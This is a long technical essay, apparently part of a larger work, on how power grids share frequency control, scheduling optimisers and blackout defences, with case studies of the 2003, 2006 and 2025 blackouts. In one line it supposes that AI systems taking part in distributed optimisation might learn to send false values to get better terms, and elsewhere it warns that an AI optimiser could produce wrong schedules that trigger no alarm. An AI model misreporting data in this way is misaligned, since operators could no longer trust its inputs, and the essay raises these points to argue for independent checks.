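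Something similar happened in January 2019. ENTSO-E's *Technical Report on the January 2019 Significant Frequency Deviations in Continental Europe* (2019) describes a long-lasting deviation to which a measurement error at the German operator TenneT contributed. On the evening of 10 January, this coincided with one of the short frequency swings that recur in Europe, typically around the change of the hour, when many plants move to new schedules together. Frequency stood at 49.8 Hz for nine seconds (ENTSO-E, 2019), the largest deviation since 2006. Operators managed the situation through teleconferences until TenneT found and corrected the error the next morning.

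A shared meter prevents this failure. According to NERC, neighbouring areas agree on one meter at each border and both use its readings. A meter error then enters their two calculations with opposite signs, so it no longer affects frequency, though the flow between the areas still drifts from its schedule.

The other weakness is the assumption that the areas' errors are mostly independent, which ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), part of the operating agreement for Continental Europe, makes when it calculates each area's error limits. If 25 areas each have a typical error of 100 MW and the errors are independent, many of them cancel and the total is typically about 500 MW. If all the areas err in the same direction, the total is 2,500 MW. The hourly swings are a mild form of this problem, and a more severe form could occur if every operator used the same forecasting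 model.

Operators would save some money by replacing their separate controllers with one. If one area is 200 MW short while its neighbour has 150 MW too much, a common controller needs to activate only 50 MW, provided the lines between them have enough spare capacity. European operators already get much of this saving without merging their controllers. Common platforms calculate how far the areas' needs cancel out and send correction signals to each operator's own controller. A faulty correction could reach many controllers, but each operator can switch its controller to another mode. The policy requires every controller to have modes for using only frequency, using only border flows, holding the output constant, and letting staff enter values by hand.

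### Why voltage is mostly a local matter

Unlike frequency, voltage can be low in one city and normal in another 200 kilometres away. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without delivering any net energy. The voltage drop along a line is roughly

ΔV ≈ (R · P + X · Q) / V

where P is the ordinary power on the line, Q the reactive power, R the line's resistance (here not the droop setting) and X its reactance, which is its opposition to changes in current. On high-voltage lines X is many times larger than R, so reactive power has a much stronger effect on voltage than the same amount of ordinary power.

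Reactive power is hard to send over long distances because it lowers the voltage along the line. A typical 400-kilovolt line has a reactance of about 0.3 ohms per kilometre, or 30 ohms over 100 kilometres. Sending 400 megavars of reactive power that far lowers the voltage by about 30 × 400 / 400 = 30 kilovolts. Over 300 kilometres, the same formula gives 90 kilovolts, far more than equipment can tolerate. An area short of reactive power therefore has to produce it nearby.

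Most voltage-control equipment acts on local measurements. Automatic regulators hold the voltage at each generator, while transformers adjust in small steps and substations switch capacitors on or off. A regional control room sets their targets, because neighbouring plants set to slightly different voltages can work against each other. Neighbouring regions also have to agree on how much reactive power may cross their border. None of this requires a continental controller, though voltage problems can still spread when plants disconnect to protect themselves, as they did in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

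### What inverters change

Solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current under software control. Inverters don't add inertia the way a heavy generator does. ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) projected a steady decline in inertia from 2025 to 2040. If H in the earlier example fell from 4 to 2 seconds, the 3 GW loss would make frequency fall at 0.125 Hz per second, and operators would have half as much time to respond.

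The effect of lower inertia depends on the grid. ENTSO-E does not consider it critical for a 3,000 MW loss as long as Continental Europe stays connected, but expects a significant effect if the system splits, as it did in 2006. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase 2* (2023) therefore examined many ways the area could split in two and calculated how fast frequency would initially change in each. In the smaller Nordic system, the concern is how far frequency falls, because it does not yet change fast enough to make generators disconnect, according to ENTSO-E's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025).

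Low inertia means that operators have to share more rules. The Nordic countries have a common minimum level of inertia, which no single operator could guarantee alone. European rules also set a rate of frequency change that plants and other large equipment must withstand without disconnecting, as ENTSO-E's *RoCoF withstand capability* explains. Otherwise, a fast fall in frequency could disconnect plants and make the fall even faster.

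Inverters can also respond faster than a steam or water turbine, if they have stored energy or spare output to draw on. A battery can change its output in a fraction of a second to make up for some of the missing inertia. But NERC warns that quick devices can "bounce" in opposite directions and destabilise the grid. The response also depends on software, which a manufacturer may be able to change remotely. One company could then alter how thousands of plants behave, even though each responds only to its own local measurements.

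Some grids may also come to need fast communication. In a large grid, generators at one end can speed up while those at the other slow down, then the pattern reverses, with each swing lasting several seconds. Stabilisers at individual plants usually damp these swings, but local measurements sometimes don't capture enough of them. Wide-area damping control adds synchronised measurements from distant points and uses them to adjust batteries or direct-current lines to counter the swing. Engineers in the western United States did this with a large direct-current line in the 1970s. New power flow patterns and the shift to inverters could make it useful in more places.

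Delay is the main difficulty. If each cycle of a swing takes four seconds, a signal that arrives 0.2 seconds late shifts the correction by only 18 degrees of the cycle. With a one-second delay, the correction stops damping the swing, and with a two-second delay, it amplifies the swing. Operators therefore need a fast shared signal, but each device can keep its own controller and return to local measurements if the signal fails.

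### Shared rules, shared signals and shared decisions

Relays, inertia, droop and emergency load shedding need shared rules, which operators can agree on months in advance. An EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, lists 27 items that the operators of a synchronous area must work out together where they apply, including the size of reserves, the limits on frequency and the procedures for emergencies. Voltage needs fewer shared rules, mostly between neighbouring operators.

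Automatic generation control also needs shared signals. Neighbouring regions have to use the same schedules and the same readings of the power crossing their border, and all regions have to aim for the same frequency. In Continental Europe, one operator serves as Time Monitor. It compares clocks driven by the grid's frequency with official time, and if they differ by more than 20 seconds, it normally moves the next day's target by 0.01 Hz. If its message doesn't arrive, the other operators use 50 Hz, so a lost message has little effect. This default is a good model for any signal that many regions depend on, including one from an AI system.

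Operators need a shared decision-maker when their actions can conflict and there is no time to negotiate. ENTSO-E's policy gives two coordination centres this role in Continental Europe. If frequency stays more than 0.1 Hz from its target for over five minutes, or more than 0.05 Hz for over 15, an alert begins, and operators share information and take prepared countermeasures. If they make contradictory requests about escalating the alert, the responsible centre decides. Overloaded lines raise the same problem, which reliability coordinators settle in North America. Dispatch may need a shared decision-maker even in normal conditions. Paganini argues that it requires centralised optimisation, though separate operators might reach a similar result by exchanging data.

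An AI operator responsible for a whole continent would still have to rely on equipment at the plants and substations to respond in the first seconds after a failure. But it could gain a great deal of control by choosing the droop settings, reserve shares and disconnection thresholds that this equipment uses. Regional operators could keep their own control rooms and controllers while one organisation decided how their grids would respond to a failure.

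## Scheduling power plants: one optimiser or many that exchange data

Separate operators can hold a shared frequency because each can measure its own shortfall at its borders. Scheduling power plants is harder to divide, because an operator cannot tell from its own meters whether a neighbour has cheaper power to spare or whether its own schedule will overload a line elsewhere. The strongest engineering argument for concentrating control is that a single optimiser, a program with every plant's costs and every line's limits, can work out both at once.

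### Why one region's schedule loads another's lines

Electric power divides over every path between a plant and its customers, and paths with more reactance carry less of it. Suppose three identical lines connect nodes 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, and a different operator runs each node. Power sent from node 1 to node 3 flows both over the direct line and over the two lines that pass through node 2. The path through node 2 has twice the reactance, so it carries one-third of the power and the direct line carries two-thirds.

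Customers at node 3 need 300 MW. A plant at node 1 makes power for $20 per megawatt-hour and a plant at node 2 for $50. Line 1–3 has a limit of 160 MW, which already leaves room for the N-1 rule. If the cheap plant supplies everything, it puts 200 MW on that line. Replacing some of its output with power from node 2 helps less than one might expect, because a third of that power also reaches node 3 over line 1–3, by way of node 1. With outputs g₁ and g₂, the conditions are

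g₁ + g₂ = 300

⅔ · g₁ + ⅓ · g₂ ≤ 160

Together they give g₁ ≤ 180. The cheapest safe schedule is 180 MW from node 1 and 120 MW from node 2.

Operators who made deals in pairs would probably miss it. The operator at node 3 might buy 160 MW from node 1, because that is the most the direct line can carry, and the rest from node 2.

| Schedule | Node 1 | Node 2 | Flow on line 1–3 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
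| Cheap plant alone | 300 MW | 0 MW | 200 MW (over the limit) | $6,000 |
| Deals in pairs | 160 MW | 140 MW | 153 MW | $10,200 |
| Joint optimum | 180 MW | 120 MW | 160 MW | $9,600 |

The pairwise deals are safe here but cost $600 an hour more than necessary. Other deals would not be safe. If node 3 bought everything from node 2, 100 MW would flow over line 1–3, even though the operator at node 1 had no part in the deal. Paganini argues that, for this reason, power flow rules out a market of simple pairwise trades.

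Prices in such a grid can also look wrong because they can be higher than what any plant charges. To deliver one more megawatt to node 3 without overloading the line, the plant at node 2 has to produce two more and the plant at node 1 one less, which costs 2 × $50 − $20 = $80. If the plant at node 2 raises its price by $1, the price at node 3 rises by $2. Paganini warns that power-flow limits make the results less transparent and increase market power. A single optimiser would calculate the $80 correctly, but it would not remove the advantage the plant at node 2 gets from its location.

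### What wider coordination has saved

The Western Energy Imbalance Market is the best-documented case. It lets areas trade power within the hour when demand or wind output differs from plan. The California system operator, CAISO, reported savings of $520 million for the third quarter of 2026 and $9.6 billion since 2014 in *Cost savings for participants in both markets continue to grow*. It reported savings of $1.62 billion for 2025 in *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026).

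CAISO served 239 million megawatt-hours in 2025, about 24 per cent of demand in the West, according to its *Key Statistics* (2026). If the market covers 80 per cent of Western demand, the 2025 savings come to roughly $2 per megawatt-hour. Day-ahead prices in California and in PacifiCorp's areas averaged about $26 per megawatt-hour in May–July 2026, so the saving is large enough to matter but doesn't greatly change anyone's bill. Savings are also uneven, with NV Energy saving $72 million in the second quarter of 2026 and the small Turlock Irrigation District $0.8 million, according to CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts* (2026).

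CAISO calculates these figures itself, using a method it sets out in *EIM Quarterly Benefit Report Methodology* (2026). For every five minutes, it compares the actual dispatch with a simulated one in which each area covers the same imbalance from its own plants:

saving = cost without transfers − (actual dispatch cost + cost of transfers)

Smaller terms account for shared reserves and greenhouse-gas payments. An exporting area has a negative transfer cost, so its profit counts as a saving.

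The estimated savings depend on how CAISO simulates the case without transfers, which nobody can observe. The simulation mostly ignores line limits inside each area, which CAISO says tends to understate the savings. When an area's own plants can't cover the imbalance, CAISO assigns a penalty price to the missing energy. CAISO corrected the method for the fourth quarter of 2025. In its example, a wind farm has a schedule of 100 MW, a 15-minute forecast of 73 MW and a five-minute forecast of 16 MW. The old method counted the 57 MW difference between the two forecasts as if the market had ordered the farm to produce less. Savings from before and after the correction are therefore not strictly comparable. None of the estimates subtract what participants pay for software, staff and market fees.

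CAISO compares coordinated areas with areas that don't trade within the hour at all. Its figures are therefore evidence for wide coordination, but they don't show whether several optimisers that exchanged data could have saved nearly as much as one.

### The day-ahead extension

Since May 1, 2026, CAISO has also run an Extended Day-Ahead Market. Its savings have been small so far, at $11.38 million in the first two months and $21.40 million in the third quarter. That is less than one would expect, given that a day's notice lets CAISO schedule plants that take hours to start, and that utilities plan far more of their power a day ahead than in the last few minutes.

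The Six Cities, a group of Californian municipal utilities, called the first result negligible. They pointed out that over the same two months, the real-time market had saved California and PacifiCorp four times as much while handling about a tenth of the energy. In *ISO's Responses to Stakeholder Comments for June's report* (2026), CAISO replied that the day-ahead market had only two participating companies, itself and PacifiCorp, and that the real-time market had saved half as much when it started with the same two. Both points are fair. The Six Cities also asked CAISO to compare each area's savings with its market charges. CAISO said the two measure different things and that it couldn't separate the new market's costs from those of other changes it made on the same day, so the net gain is unknown.

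The lines between the areas also limit the gain, because even better software can only send power over lines that exist and that their owners have made available. Hildebrandt (2026), who heads CAISO's own monitoring department, describes transfer capacity as relatively limited in his *Department of Market Monitoring report*. California exported about 230 MW on average to PacifiCorp's western area in sunny hours, while average demand in the three areas, after subtracting wind and solar, peaked at 35,193 MW.

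Hildebrandt also found an error that one shared program can spread to everyone's accounts. As in the triangle, customers in one area can pay for congestion on another area's lines, and the market returns part of that money to them. Hildebrandt estimates that PacifiCorp's areas should have received about $30,000 in total for May to July, but they received $3.2 million. No one lost power, and CAISO can correct the payments later, but the error lasted three months.

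CAISO produces the savings estimates, as it does for the real-time market. Bautista Alderete (2026) explained to CAISO's governors in *Extended day-ahead market benefits methodology* that CAISO reruns each day's market with every area in isolation, and participants then check the result for their own area. *CAISO's load-balancing EDAM math doesn't add up, says CPUC staff* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that staff of California's utility regulator have asked CAISO to publish the method behind discrepancies in its public day-ahead data.

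Utilities' forecasts differ on which market is better. Portland General Electric joined CAISO's market in October 2026 and expects to save about $14 million a year once the market is fully built out, according to T&D World's *PGE Begins Operations in CAISO Extended Day-Ahead Market*. Studies it commissioned favoured CAISO's market over the alternatives. Arizona Public Service expects to save $10–13 million a year in CAISO's market but $24–48 million in Markets+, a rival that SPP plans to start in 2027, according to KJZZ's *Arizona utilities will join new energy trading market* (2026).

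The choice is also about authority. Supporters of Markets+ like that CAISO won't run it. Nick Myers, an Arizona regulator, says CAISO has at times withheld power that Arizona had bought for emergencies. According to California Political Review's *California's electricity market's big week* (2026), California has agreed to pass oversight of its markets to an independent organisation, and energy leaders chose its first board members in September 2026. Myers replies that the new board will only set rules, while CAISO's staff will still control the flows. The Bonneville Power Administration, the Northwest's largest supplier, chose Markets+ in 2025 but is now reconsidering.

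If both markets go ahead, the West will have two large optimisers, and each one's schedules will send power over lines in the other's territory. The triangle problem would reappear at their border. Even two very concentrated operators need to exchange data, unless one absorbs the other.

### Regions that exchange only border values

In the triangle, separate operators could coordinate through a price on line 1–3. Suppose each plant paid $90 for every megawatt-hour it sent over that line. The plant at node 1 sends two-thirds of its output over the line, so its power would cost $20 + $60 = $80 per megawatt-hour at node 3. The plant at node 2 sends one-third, so its power would cost $50 + $30 = $80. Each operator would need to know the price of the line but not the other's costs.

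A price alone cannot hold the flow on the line at 160 MW, though. At $89 the buyer would take everything from node 1, and at $91 everything from node 2, so the flow would jump between 200 and 100 MW.

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) avoids this by adding a penalty for disagreement. In *Distributed AC-DC Optimal Power Flow in the European Transmission Grid with ADMM*, Huebner, Rink and colleagues (2019) cut each cross-border line in the middle and had the regions on both sides calculate the voltage and power flow at the cut. The two regions have to agree, because only one set of values is physically possible at that point. In simplified form, let fₖ be the cost of region k's schedule xₖ, yₖ the border values that follow from it, z the latest compromise, λₖ a price on the border values and ρ the strength of the penalty. One round goes as follows.

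1. Each region finds the schedule that minimises fₖ(xₖ) + λₖ · yₖ + (ρ/2) · (yₖ − z)², within its own limits.
2. Neighbours send each other their border values yₖ.
3. They set the new compromise z to the average of the two.
4. Each region updates its price: λₖ ← λₖ + ρ · (yₖ − z).
5. If the values still differ by more than an agreed tolerance, they start another round.

An invented example shows how the method converges. Region A can export power at $20 per megawatt-hour, plus $0.10 for every megawatt it already exports. Region B saves $50 per megawatt-hour it imports, minus $0.10 for every megawatt it already imports. A single optimiser would set the transfer at 150 MW, where one more megawatt-hour would cost A $35 and save B $35. The regions start from the last hour's transfer of 100 MW and a price of $30, with ρ = 0.1. B pays the price and A receives it, so λ is positive for B and negative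 for A.

| Round | Price | A offers | B requests | Compromise | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | 100 MW | 150 MW | 125 MW | $32.50 |
| 2 | $32.50 | 125 MW | 150 MW | 137.5 MW | $33.75 |
| 3 | $33.75 | 137.5 MW | 150 MW | 143.75 MW | $34.38 |

The disagreement halves each round and falls below 1 MW in round 7. Neither region has disclosed a plant's cost or taken orders from anyone else. With ADMM, the regions could also use completely different software, since their programs only need to exchange border values in the same format. Every region still depends on the shared procedure, however.

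Distributed optimisation has several variants. In *A Benchmark Library for Distributed Power System Analysis and Optimization* (2025), the regions take turns, so each can use its neighbours' newest voltages. *Impact of Communication Delay on Asynchronous Distributed Optimal Power Flow Using ADMM* (2017) covers an asynchronous version, in which regions don't all have to wait for the slowest one.

### How close the regions get to the central answer

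Huebner and colleagues tested ADMM on a model of the European grid with 24 countries, 5,707 nodes and 315 GW of demand. The countries ranged from 8 nodes in North Macedonia to 1,535 in France, and 216 lines connected them. ADMM converged in 166 rounds to a solution whose cost was within 0.02 per cent of the central solution's. Earlier large-scale tests they cite had gaps of 0.43 to 1 per cent.

These percentages matter because the modelled system cost €15.2 million an hour. A gap of 0.02 per cent is about €3,000 an hour, or €26 million a year, and a gap of 1 per cent would cost €1.3 billion a year.

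The test was easier than real dispatch. Huebner and colleagues gave every plant the same price, €50 per megawatt-hour, so the optimiser could save money only by reducing losses in the grid. If losses were 2 per cent of output, a gap of 0.02 per cent of total cost would equal 1 per cent of the cost that the optimiser could influence. They also list no limits on alternating-current lines among their constraints, so a conflict like the one over line 1–3 could not arise. The result shows that two dozen regions can agree on border values across a continent, but not that they would come within 0.02 per cent of the optimum on a congested grid with cheap and expensive plants.

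Another difficulty is that alternating-current power flow and decisions to start a plant make real scheduling non-convex. This means that a schedule no small change can improve may still not be the cheapest overall. It can also prevent agreement. A plant that can run only at zero or above 200 MW can't run at a compromise level of 100 MW, so the rounds may alternate without converging. According to the 2017 paper on communication delay, engineers usually raise the penalty from round to round to force agreement. Huebner and colleagues did this too, and found that stronger penalties brought faster agreement but costlier schedules.

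A central optimiser also has to deal with non-convexity, and Huebner and colleagues expected theirs to find only a good local solution. But it can compare combinations of plants across the whole grid. Their test covered a single moment and didn't include deciding which plants to start. Those decisions make up most of the work in a day-ahead market, so the evidence for ADMM is weaker there than for adjusting plants that are already running.

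If each round took two seconds, 166 rounds would last five and a half minutes, too long for a five-minute dispatch. The regions could stop early, since their total cost came very close to the central one within 30 rounds, but their border values didn't match yet. Real flows would then differ from the plan, which might push a line over its limit. *Optimally Managing the Impacts of Convergence Tolerance for Distributed Optimal Power Flow* (2023) studies this trade-off. The simplest precaution is to plan with a margin, for example by treating the 160 MW line as a 157 MW line, which gives up a little cheap power.

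Central optimisation can be slow on a large grid. E&E News reported in 2021 that MISO's day-ahead program had to choose among 6,726 generating units under roughly 15,000 line restrictions, and took around two hours. A team led by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was trying to cut this to 20 minutes by running several solution methods in parallel on one cluster of computers. MISO could split up the computing this way and keep sole authority over scheduling, so slow software is not in itself a reason to have more operators.

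The argument for dividing the calculation is stronger in local distribution grids, where millions of batteries, car chargers and solar panels may need schedules. Paganini thinks central dispatch is infeasible there because it involves too many variables. He also says local grids are easier to manage separately because they usually branch like a tree, without loops. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) applies ADMM to such a grid with simplified equations, then checks the final schedule with a full power-flow calculation.

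### Lost and false messages

Every round of ADMM depends on messages between neighbours. In the example with regions A and B, suppose A's offer of 125 MW is lost in round 2 and B uses the old offer of 100 MW. B's price then rises to $35, while A's rises only to $33.75. In round 3, both regions propose 137.5 MW. If they check only whether their numbers match, they will stop there, 12.5 MW short of the best transfer. The mistake costs just $16 an hour, but neither region has any sign of it.

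A standard second test, which the 2026 study of local grids also uses, checks whether the values are still changing from round to round. With this test the regions would continue, but they would settle at 143.75 MW because their prices still differ by $1.25. They would also need to compare prices to get back to 150 MW.

A false message can do more harm. Suppose the two regions have settled at 150 MW when a fault begins to add 20 MW to every offer that B receives from A. After a few rounds, the planned transfer keeps growing by 5 MW each round, while the two prices drift apart. The regions would notice that they weren't reaching agreement, but they would need a limit on the number of rounds and a safe schedule to use when they reach that limit, for which the last agreed transfer would often be adequate.

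*Assessing the Impacts of Nonideal Communications on Distributed Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2021) compares ADMM with two similar methods under random noise, large errors and lost messages. It also cites earlier work in which false values slowed one of these methods when it was used to schedule plants. Both this comparison and the European test are simulations, so they don't establish how ADMM would perform with real control centres and communication faults. Regions could also send false values on purpose to get better terms, and AI systems might learn to do so without anyone intending it.

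### Europe's shared algorithms

Europe combines national operators with a shared optimiser. Around noon each day, power exchanges collect bids for the next day from nearly all EU countries and Norway. One algorithm, Euphemia, then calculates the prices and cross-border trades together. National operators keep authority over their grids and supply the algorithm with limits on how much trade the lines can carry. In much of Europe they do this by stating what share of each trade would flow over each critical line, like the two-thirds and one-third in the triangle.

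Euphemia does less than a single optimiser for the whole grid would, because it mostly treats a country as one zone or a few and ignores the lines inside each zone. In most countries, plant owners then decide which plants to run. The national operator checks the result against its own grid model and pays some plants to change their output if a line would overload. In Germany these corrections have cost billions of euros a year. Part of that cost arises because the joint calculation ignores internal lines, but the underlying cause is a lack of lines from the windy north to the south.

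Closer to real time, separate platforms select the cheapest reserves across borders. One of them, PICASSO, sends updated corrections to the operators' controllers every few seconds. Italy's operator, Terna, suspended its participation in March 2024 after price spikes.

This arrangement is legally a federation but technically concentrated, because every country in the day-ahead market depends on the same algorithm, developed by one Belgian company, N-SIDE. The exchanges take turns running the calculation, and others stand ready to take over if one computer centre fails. This backup does not protect against a mistake in the algorithm, since the substitute would run the same code and get the same wrong answer.

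A failure does less harm when there is more time to correct it. On June 25, 2024, a technical fault cut the exchange EPEX Spot off from the joint auction, so it had to hold separate national auctions. German prices for some hours of the next day rose to many times their usual level. The power supply continued because grid operators still had the night to correct schedules and had kept their own control rooms and reserves. If a balancing platform that recalculates every few seconds fails, operators don't have that time, so each operator's controller has to return to local control automatically.

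The Western market in the United States has a similar safeguard. Before each day-ahead run, CAISO tests whether every area has arranged enough supply and reserve of its own, and Hildebrandt found failures on only three days from May to July 2026. Arizona Public Service says it doesn't count on market purchases when it calculates how much capacity it needs. Such rules reduce the savings from sharing, because each area maintains plants that might be unnecessary under shared optimisation, but they let every area supply its own customers if the shared program stops.

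An AI optimiser could produce a wrong schedule that looks normal and triggers no alarm. This is harder to guard against than a program that stops running, so each operator needs its own model, preferably from a different software supplier, to check the flows before accepting the schedule. Checking a schedule takes much less computing than finding one, so even a small operator could do it.

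## How blackouts cross regional borders

The lines that let regions trade cheap power and share reserves can also carry a failure from one region to the next. Bialek (2024), a power-systems researcher, counts seven blackouts in 2003 that together affected 112 million people in five countries. None began with a shortage of power plants, and the grids were not under unusual stress beforehand. Local disturbances will always happen, so Bialek asks why these spread.

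Two opposite remedies seem plausible. If operators failed because they couldn't see problems in neighboring grids, a single controller monitoring all the grids might have stopped the failure from spreading. But more separation might have helped if the failure spread because the grids were so tightly connected.

### From one failed line to a blackout

In an invented example, four identical lines carry 3,000 MW from region A to region B. Each carries 750 MW and can carry up to 1,000 MW, so together they just satisfy the N-1 rule.

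Once a line has failed, though, the margin is gone, and a second failure would put 1,500 MW on each of the last two lines. The operators therefore have to reduce the transfer to 2,000 MW, typically within half an hour, by raising output in B and lowering it in A. A second failure is then harmless, but if it happens before they reduce the transfer, relays soon disconnect the last two lines and B suddenly lacks 3,000 MW.

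A cascade can also spread through rising voltage, without overloading any line. Power plants disconnect to avoid damage when voltage gets too high. If those plants were holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power, losing them pushes voltage higher and more plants disconnect.

Either kind of cascade can weaken the connection between two regions until their generators fall out of step. Relays then disconnect the remaining lines, because generators that are out of step can damage each other. This splits the grid into islands, and any island that can't balance its own supply and demand within seconds blacks out.

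Control-room staff can usually act only in the early part of a cascade, which may last an hour. The later part is over in seconds or minutes.

### North America, 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It started in the area served by FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Shortly after 2:14 pm, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working, and the staff didn't notice. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although each was carrying less than its rated limit. FirstEnergy should have restored its safety margin after each loss, but for most of that time its staff didn't know the lines were out.

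MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, was supposed to catch problems that a single utility missed. But its state estimator gave no usable results for most of the afternoon, partly because it lacked data on the status of lines elsewhere and partly because an analyst had forgotten to switch its automatic runs back on. PJM, which coordinated the neighbouring area to the south, could see signs of trouble near the border, but the two coordinators had no joint procedure for dealing with an overload there.

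Smaller lines then failed one after another. At 4:06 a relay disconnected another major line, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio. By 4:13 it was essentially over. Investigators later concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron (2.4 per cent of the demand that eventually lost power) before 4:06 could have prevented the rest of the cascade.

Operators wasted the hour before 4:06 because they coordinated poorly and were not aware enough of the grid's condition. Tight coupling then caused the damage over the next seven minutes, as power surged over every remaining path too fast for any control room to keep up. The cascade stopped where lines opened and left islands that could balance their own supply and demand. Most of New England kept its power, as did part of western New York, which has large hydroelectric plants. The blackout affected about 10 per cent of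 the Eastern Interconnection's load. It did not spread to the Western or Texas grids, which connect to the Eastern grid only through a few small direct-current links. Some US customers waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The Task Force attributed the blackout to inadequacies in four areas: understanding of the system, awareness of its condition, tree trimming and support from reliability coordinators. Its final report, *August 14th Blackout*, made 46 recommendations. The most important was that Congress make reliability standards mandatory, which it did in 2005. Others called for clearer authority for reliability coordinators, better real-time tools and better data exchange. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported that the investigators wanted a single entity to write and enforce the rules. Separate operators could keep running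 the grids under those rules.

### Continental Europe, 2006

On the evening of 4 November 2006, E.ON Netz, then one of Germany's four transmission operators, switched off a double line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. UCTE, the association of continental operators that preceded ENTSO-E, explains in its *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* how this cut off power to more than 15 million households.

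E.ON Netz had planned the switching for 1 am on 5 November. Its neighbours, RWE in western Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, had checked the plan, and the operators had agreed to reduce cross-border trade for it. Then the shipyard asked to move the passage three hours earlier. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed on 3 November but told its neighbours only at 7 pm on 4 November, too late under the market's rules to reduce trade.

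RWE ran an N-1 calculation just before the switching and found its own grid heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz's staff did not run the calculation, but judged from experience that their grid would be secure too. At 9:39 pm the line was off, and more than 600 MW moved onto another line, which connected the E.ON and RWE grids. The relay at E.ON's end of that line was set to open at 3,000 amperes, and the one at RWE's end at 2,100. E.ON's dispatchers were not using RWE's figure, although RWE says it had supplied it years earlier and mentioned it again by phone that evening.

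At 10:08 RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON's staff connected two busbars, the metal bars that join lines inside a substation, expecting to lower the current by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67. RWE's relay disconnected the line two seconds later, and within another 15 seconds so many other lines had disconnected that the grid split into three parts.

The western part, from Portugal to western Germany, lost 8,940 MW of imports, less than 5 per cent of what it was using. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. That fall caused a larger loss, as about 10,900 MW of generation disconnected, much of it from small wind and combined heat-and-power plants that were required to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. Operators and automatic relays cut off customers using about 17,000 MW to bring the region back into balance. In the north-east, surplus power pushed frequency up to about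 51.4 Hz, and small plants that had disconnected reconnected automatically and made the overloads worse.

Better coordination could have prevented the blackout at several points between 3 November and 10:10 pm the next day. Once the line between E.ON and RWE had opened, the failure spread across the continent in seconds because the grids were tightly coupled. Automatic load shedding in each operator's area then stopped it, without instructions from any central controller. Reconnecting the three parts took 38 minutes. Several attempts failed because each operator could see only part of the grid, and some local distribution companies restored customers without consulting their transmission operator.

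UCTE concluded that the operators' decentralised responsibilities had proved efficient. UCTE was the operators' own association, and its investigators did not audit the information the operators gave them. But the restoration times support at least part of the claim, since every country was back to normal in under two hours. Sir John Mogg, who headed the council of European energy regulators, drew a different lesson within days of the blackout. Agence Europe's *Mobilisation of actors to investigate blackout of 4 November* quotes him calling for "an integrated electricity grid subject to proper regulatory oversight". UCTE's recommendations would have partly satisfied him. Operators were to simulate failures outside their own areas, train together and build a platform that showed everyone the state of the whole grid in real time.

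### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power (25,638 MW and 5,900 MW), according to the trade site Digital Substation. France lost 7 MW, according to Power Peak Digest. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout driven by excessive voltage. A panel of 49 people from grid operators, coordination centres and regulators published the report in March 2026.

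In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to surge back and forth, first across the Iberian Peninsula and then across Europe. The Spanish and French operators coordinated their response under a common protocol. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists their measures, which included reducing the flow to France and switching on more lines. The swings died down, but the response made high voltage on the grid slightly worse, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage.

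Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives most of the times below, and Digital Substation gives the last.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect (928 MW) |
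| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

Spanish rules made most renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If a group of plants absorbs 0.2 megavars for every megawatt, cutting its output by 500 MW removes 100 megavars of absorption while voltage is already rising. Several large conventional plants provided less voltage control than the rules required. Shunt reactors, which also absorb reactive power, could have helped, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

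Spain also had very little margin between the highest voltage it allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Its 400-kilovolt grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, but some plants only had to stay connected up to 435. Many plants had protective relays that disconnected them even earlier than the rules allowed. Small rooftop solar systems, which operators couldn't monitor, also disconnected.

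Ordinary safeguards did little to stop the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. The grid had passed the N-1 calculations that morning, according to Digital Substation. Load shedding worked as designed, but it responds to low frequency, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised either. Europe's common incident scale would have given no warning, because it counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds. The relevant chapter of the final report is reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*, on the law blog gruizlegal (2026).

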